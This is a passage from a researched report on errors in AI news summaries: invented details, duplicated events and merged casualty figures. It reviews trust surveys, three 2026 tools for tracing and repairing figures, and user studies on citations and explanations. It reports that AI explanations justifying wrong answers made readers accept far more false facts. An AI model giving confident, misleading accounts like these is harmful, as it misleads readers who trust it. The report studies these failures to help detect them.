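The BBC published *Trusted News*, its research with Ipsos on public attitudes, alongside the 2025 broadcasters' study. It draws on an online survey of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 in May 2025. The EBU and BBC report that just over a third of respondents, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information.

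These answers describe people's general confidence and do not show how often they accept a particular false statement. The experiments above give reason to doubt that the other two thirds would be much better at spotting one.

When a summary is wrong, people hold both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. In the survey, 36% said that AI providers should ensure the accuracy and quality of the answers, according to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. But 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. They were predicting their own reaction, and nobody observed whether their trust fell.

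A second survey, which Ipsos conducted in April and May 2025 and describes in *Generative AI and Audiences*, had similar results, although it covered the use of AI in the media more broadly. Of those surveyed, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern the technology, but people still held media brands directly responsible. The survey also found that 43% would be more likely to trust AI in news if someone had checked the facts.

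Whom readers blame for an error also affects who hears about it. A reader who thinks a newspaper got the death toll wrong will complain to the newspaper, if to anyone. The editors will check their article, find the correct number and perhaps conclude that the reader misread it. They can identify the cause only if the reader mentions the summary or sends a screenshot, so some errors in AI summaries may lead to unexplained complaints about accurate articles. This too is an inference, based on how the summaries reach people.

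### What gives each kind of error away

Readers need different things to notice each type of error. The comparison below is an inference from the three articles about the fire. Article A reports 12 dead and 40 injured, B reports 15 dead and 38 injured, and C reports 14 dead and 52 injured.

| Error | Clue in the summary itself | What one article shows | What a reader needs to be sure |
|---|---|---|---|
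| Repeated point: "Fifteen people died. The blaze claimed 15 lives." | both sentences | nothing further | the summary alone |
| Duplicated event: "Two fires killed 12 and 15 people." | two similar fires at about the same time | one fire | two articles that clearly describe the same factory |
| Invented detail: "An electrical fault started the fire." | none, if it is plausible | no cause | all three articles |
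| Merged figure, by recombination: "15 dead and 52 injured" | none | at least one different number | B and C side by side |
| Merged figure, by addition: "27 died." | none | a much lower toll | A and B, and the knowledge that they cover one fire |

A repeated point is the easiest of these errors to notice and usually the least harmful. Readers may still overlook it if several sentences separate the two versions, or if their wording differs enough that they seem like separate facts.

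When a summary reports one event as two, readers can spot the error from the summary alone only if the coincidence seems odd to them. They might question two fires in one city on one day, but they are less likely to question two attacks in one week of a war. Opening one article doesn't settle whether there were two fires, because a reader who finds only one there can assume that another article covers the second.

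Invented details are hard to catch because a reader has to check every source before concluding that the model made them up. Article A does not mention an electrical fault, but it doesn't rule one out, and the cause could be in B or C. People who already know the facts can spot an error without checking the sources, like the expert who came across the wrong name or the darts fans who knew that the final had not started. Few readers already know what caused a fire.

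A merged figure is different because every article contradicts it in some way, so anyone who opens A, B or C and compares both numbers will find a mismatch. If 26% of ChatGPT users really open a link, about a quarter of readers would have the evidence on their screen. But many would check only the death toll, and those who opened B would find the same figure, 15. Others would assume the count had been revised. The sum of 27 is harder to dismiss because it is far above any figure in the articles.

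Even a careful reader who opens the cited article can miss that the summary chose between conflicting reports without saying so. If the summary states that 15 people died and links to article B, the reader will find the same figure there and have no reason to look for the correction in article C.

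## Tools that trace a figure or show the disagreement

To show a reader of "15 died" the correction in article C, the software has to bring in C, because a more exact link to article B would not include it. Three systems from 2026 are designed to do this at different stages. CAMS compares the articles before it writes anything. Detect, Remask, Repair edits a finished summary when new reports arrive. DataRecycle replaces the summary with a table of reported values.

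### Choosing the evidence before writing

Guan's program CAMS ties atomic claims to exact quotations and groups the matching claims. It locates each quotation by ordinary text matching, because language models are bad at counting positions, and drops the claim if the quotation isn't in the article. A group for "a fire struck the factory" would hold quotations from A, B and C. The program also records which groups contradict each other. It then selects groups that seem important, are supported by their own quotations and add something new. After this selection, a language model writes the summary, ending each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. The program looks up these labels in a stored table, so every sentence can be traced to at least one passage. A final check repairs or deletes sentences that aren't supported by their passages.

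The design guarantees only that a passage exists, not that it supports the sentence.

Guan also tested a version that used the same claims and groups but added the citations after writing. Its citation precision was 79%, against 84% for the full program, so choosing the evidence first improved accuracy only slightly. But adding citations afterward left 11% of sentences without any, and the rest cited fewer passages (an average of 1.3 per claim instead of 1.8), because a later search tends to return only the single best match. For "15 dead and 52 injured", it might link to B but not C.

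A program can also find more of the right sources simply by citing more of everything. As a control, Guan attached the second-best article to every citation, whether or not it supported the statement. The test used 450 statements that at least two articles supported:

| Method | Supporting passages found | Cited passages that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 64% | 75% |
| CAMS without grouping across articles | 31% | 62% |
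| Padding with the second-best article | 57% | 55% |
| An earlier method that selects passages before writing | 38% | 61% |

Padding found almost as many supporting passages as CAMS, but nearly half of what it cited was wrong.

On the DiverseSumm news stories, CAMS gave both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the earlier passage-selecting method and 18% for an ordinary model. In one example about a drug recall, the company blamed an impurity on an outside supplier, while investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS marked the two claims as contradictory, while the ordinary model's summary mentioned only the supplier.

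That still leaves 39% of conflicts unreported. In a separate sample, the component that recognises contradictions missed 35% of them, and each miss can lead the summary to give one side without mentioning the conflict. Guan also reports that CAMS credited each side to its source with 73% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 61% figure, which counts a conflict only if the summary credits both sides correctly.

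Three graduate students tested the citations by judging 255 claims from each system. Checking a claim took an average of 31 seconds when the ordinary model cited a whole passage, 14 seconds with the earlier method's shorter excerpts and 9 seconds with CAMS. Most of the time saved therefore came from shorter citations. The students could see only the cited text. Given "15 died" and the matching sentence from B, they would correctly have marked the claim as supported, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a missing figure.

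CAMS also takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10 and costs about eight times as much. Guan intends it for legal, medical and journalistic review, where people check several claims, rather than for summaries that people skim.

### Repairing an outdated summary

Sometimes a summary is correct when the program writes it, but later reports make it wrong. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to change only the outdated words. Kathleen McKeown, one of the researchers, helped to build SUMMONS in the 1990s.

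A detector compares the old summary with all the reports so far and scores each token (a word or part of a word) for how likely it is to need changing. The program blanks out the tokens with the highest scores. A diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, then fills the blanks using the new reports and leaves the other words unchanged.

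To train the detector, Zou and colleagues took correct summaries, hid parts of both the summary and its source, and had a model fill in the gaps in the summary. With part of the source hidden, the model often wrote something fluent but wrong. The detector learned to tell the model's words from the original ones. The labels are imperfect because correct paraphrases are also labeled as wrong.

For testing, the researchers built StreamSum, a collection of invented news stories based on real articles. Each story has four or five updates, with later updates overturning something in earlier ones. In a story about battery fires in Australia, the number of incidents rises from 1,800 to 2,140 and the death toll from three to eight. Of the 500 test stories, 206 mainly involve a revised number.

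The table compares the outdated drafts with two kinds of repair and with a new summary written from all the updates. AlignScore automatically estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the source supports a text. One of the researchers counted the outdated claims for ten stories without knowing which system had written which summary.

| Summary | AlignScore | Outdated claims per summary | Text changed | Time |
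|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated draft | 0.54 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Repaired step by step | 0.69 | 1.7 | 31% | 7.7 s |
| Repaired in one pass | 0.63 | not checked | 36% | 0.3 s |
| Written again from scratch | 0.86 | 0 | 87% | 7.7 s |

Writing a new summary was clearly more accurate than the better kind of repair and took no longer. On the stories with revised numbers, repair raised AlignScore from 0.53 to 0.69, while a new summary reached 0.85. The scores may favour a particular kind of story, because the researchers had also used AlignScore to choose the stories.

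Repairing only part of a summary is especially risky with casualty figures. Suppose the old summary says "12 dead and 40 injured", from article A, and article B then reports 15 dead and 38 injured. If the detector marks only the death toll, the repaired summary becomes "15 dead and 40 injured", a merged figure that appears in neither article. Zou and colleagues did not count such cases, but only three of the ten repaired summaries they checked were fully supported, which means many must have combined new claims with unsupported ones.

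Repair worked better on a collection of everyday dialogues, where most early summaries were still correct at the end. Repairing only the most suspicious quarter of the summaries raised AlignScore from 0.851 to 0.879, while repairing all of them raised it only to 0.858, so part of the benefit came from leaving good text unchanged.

The method also makes it easy to show readers which words have changed. For example, a news app could cross out the old toll next to the new one. Zou and colleagues scored only the output and did not test such a display on readers.

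### Keeping every reported value

*DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for answering questions such as how much solar power four countries had installed in 2025. The system sets up a table with a row for each country and a column for each quantity, then searches the web separately for every cell. A language model extracts the values, along with their units, dates and supporting sentences.

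The program turns each value into an interval. For example, 3.78 becomes 3.775 to 3.785, the range of numbers that round to it. If the intervals of several reports overlap, the program treats the reports as compatible and displays the most precise one. A language model then looks for the cause of any remaining disagreement. It may find that a value belongs to something else, that the software misread a number or unit, or that the question was ambiguous, as when "solar capacity" could mean the total or only the year's additions. If the sources really contradict each other, the program keeps all the values and shows their distribution.

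Suppose three reports give the number of dead in a fire as "at least 12", "between 10 and 15" and "20":

| Report | Interval | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| "at least 12" | 12 and above | both of the others |
| "between 10 and 15" | 10 to 15 | "at least 12" |
| "20" | 19.5 to 20.5 | "at least 12" |

"At least 12" is compatible with both of the other reports, which contradict each other, so overlap alone can't show which one it supports. The program uses open-ended values only to check compatibility and leaves them out of the display, so the reader would see a spread from 10 to 15 and a separate value near 20.

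The display can be a bar whose height at any number is the share of the evidence above that number. If the two remaining sources have equal weight, the bar is at full height up to 10, has fallen to 80% by 12 and 50% by 15, stays there until 19.5 and ends at 20.5. The 50% means that one of the two sources reports a toll of 20, not that the toll has an even chance of being 20.

Now suppose "at least 12" refers to deaths in the main hall and "between 10 and 15" to deaths in a warehouse next door. Then at least 22 people have died. But because the intervals overlap, the program will treat them as two reports of the same number unless the extraction step recorded the separate locations. The search for causes would probably not catch the mistake, because it only examines values that still disagree after the joining step.

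The program is also weak at separating outdated tolls from current ones. The published examples sort values by year, so a toll of 12 reported one morning and a toll of 14 reported the next day would belong in the same cell. The program removes identical paragraphs but cannot recognise reworded reprints, so it may count one agency's toll several times. It gives more weight to sources that cite others, contain many facts and sound neutral, but Liu and colleagues have not compared these weights with independent judgements of reliability.

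Eleven language models extracted between 80.5% and 99% of values correctly from prepared excerpts. Two groups of 12 people also tried the system. One group, working with artificial data, read the bars more accurately than conventional density curves on four of five tasks. The other group rated the panel that shows a value's sources 6.4 out of 7 for help in checking accuracy. The researchers did not systematically test whether these users found or corrected errors.

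### Which errors the designs could stop

None of the three studies measured the four main errors separately, so the following comparison is an inference from how the systems work:

| Error | CAMS | Detect, Remask, Repair | DataRecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated point | mostly prevents it by grouping, but recognised only 78% of matching claim pairs | has no step for it | prevents it, with one cell per quantity |
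| Duplicated event | exposes it if the cited passages give the same date and place | has no step for it | makes it unlikely, since the user names the event, but figures from another event can slip in |
| Invented detail | should delete it for lack of support | may replace it, or add a new one | exposes it by showing the source sentence |
| Merged figure | exposes it by citing both articles | can remove it or create it | exposes competing values, unless their intervals overlap |

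ConflictScore could flag disputed numbers in any finished text, but it would not trace or correct them.

### Whether evidence helps people catch errors

In the most relevant user study, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

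| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per fact | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Facts accepted as correct | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong facts caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it if exactly 30% of the facts in each group were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with an explanation caught far fewer errors. They also rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

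The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations. The model had to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while participants learned that a second AI would check whether the answer was correct. Explanations that gave the case both for and against an answer might do less harm.

The result for paragraphs is promising for news, because a search for the paragraphs closest to "15 died" across all three articles about the fire would probably also return the sentences with 12 and 14. But Irons and colleagues used one article at a time. When answers combined several pieces of information, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation, and seemed slightly more accurate than those with paragraphs.

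In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions, though relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had them, and those who checked trusted the answer less.

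Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment for *Human Trust in AI Search*, showing answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 US adults. Broken or invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that sources made people in its experiments less likely to rely on wrong answers. This is compatible with the findings of Ding and colleagues and of Li and Aral, who measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. A source also helps most when it plainly contradicts the answer, and article B does so less plainly because it confirms half of "15 dead and 52 injured".

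### Highlighted doubt and visible disagreement

Some systems colour the passages a model has low confidence in. In Li and Aral's experiment, such highlighting lowered trust, and people clicked less and spent less time on the answer. This happened whether only low-confidence text was orange or high-confidence text was also green. No group saw green alone, so the experiment does not show that signs of confidence by themselves lower trust.

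Lower trust is useful only if readers direct it at the sentences that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions, because they could not tell which answers with the same score were right. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The method is weakest when a model confidently repeats the same mistake. It could easily miss a merged figure, since the model has copied each number from a real article.

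Showing the disagreement might work better. In *First Impressions*, a conflict between an AI summary and user reviews roughly halved the odds that people were satisfied with the information they had. Some also asked to see how the ratings were distributed, which is close to what DataRecycle displays. However, *First Impressions* studied reviews rather than news, and people's wish for more information doesn't show that it would help them find the right answer.

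*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that two answers on the same Google page sometimes contradicted each other on baby care and pregnancy, but left the effect on users to future research. A study of that effect for casualty figures would have to test whether readers who see 12, 15 and 14 with their dates pick out the correction or trust all three numbers less.
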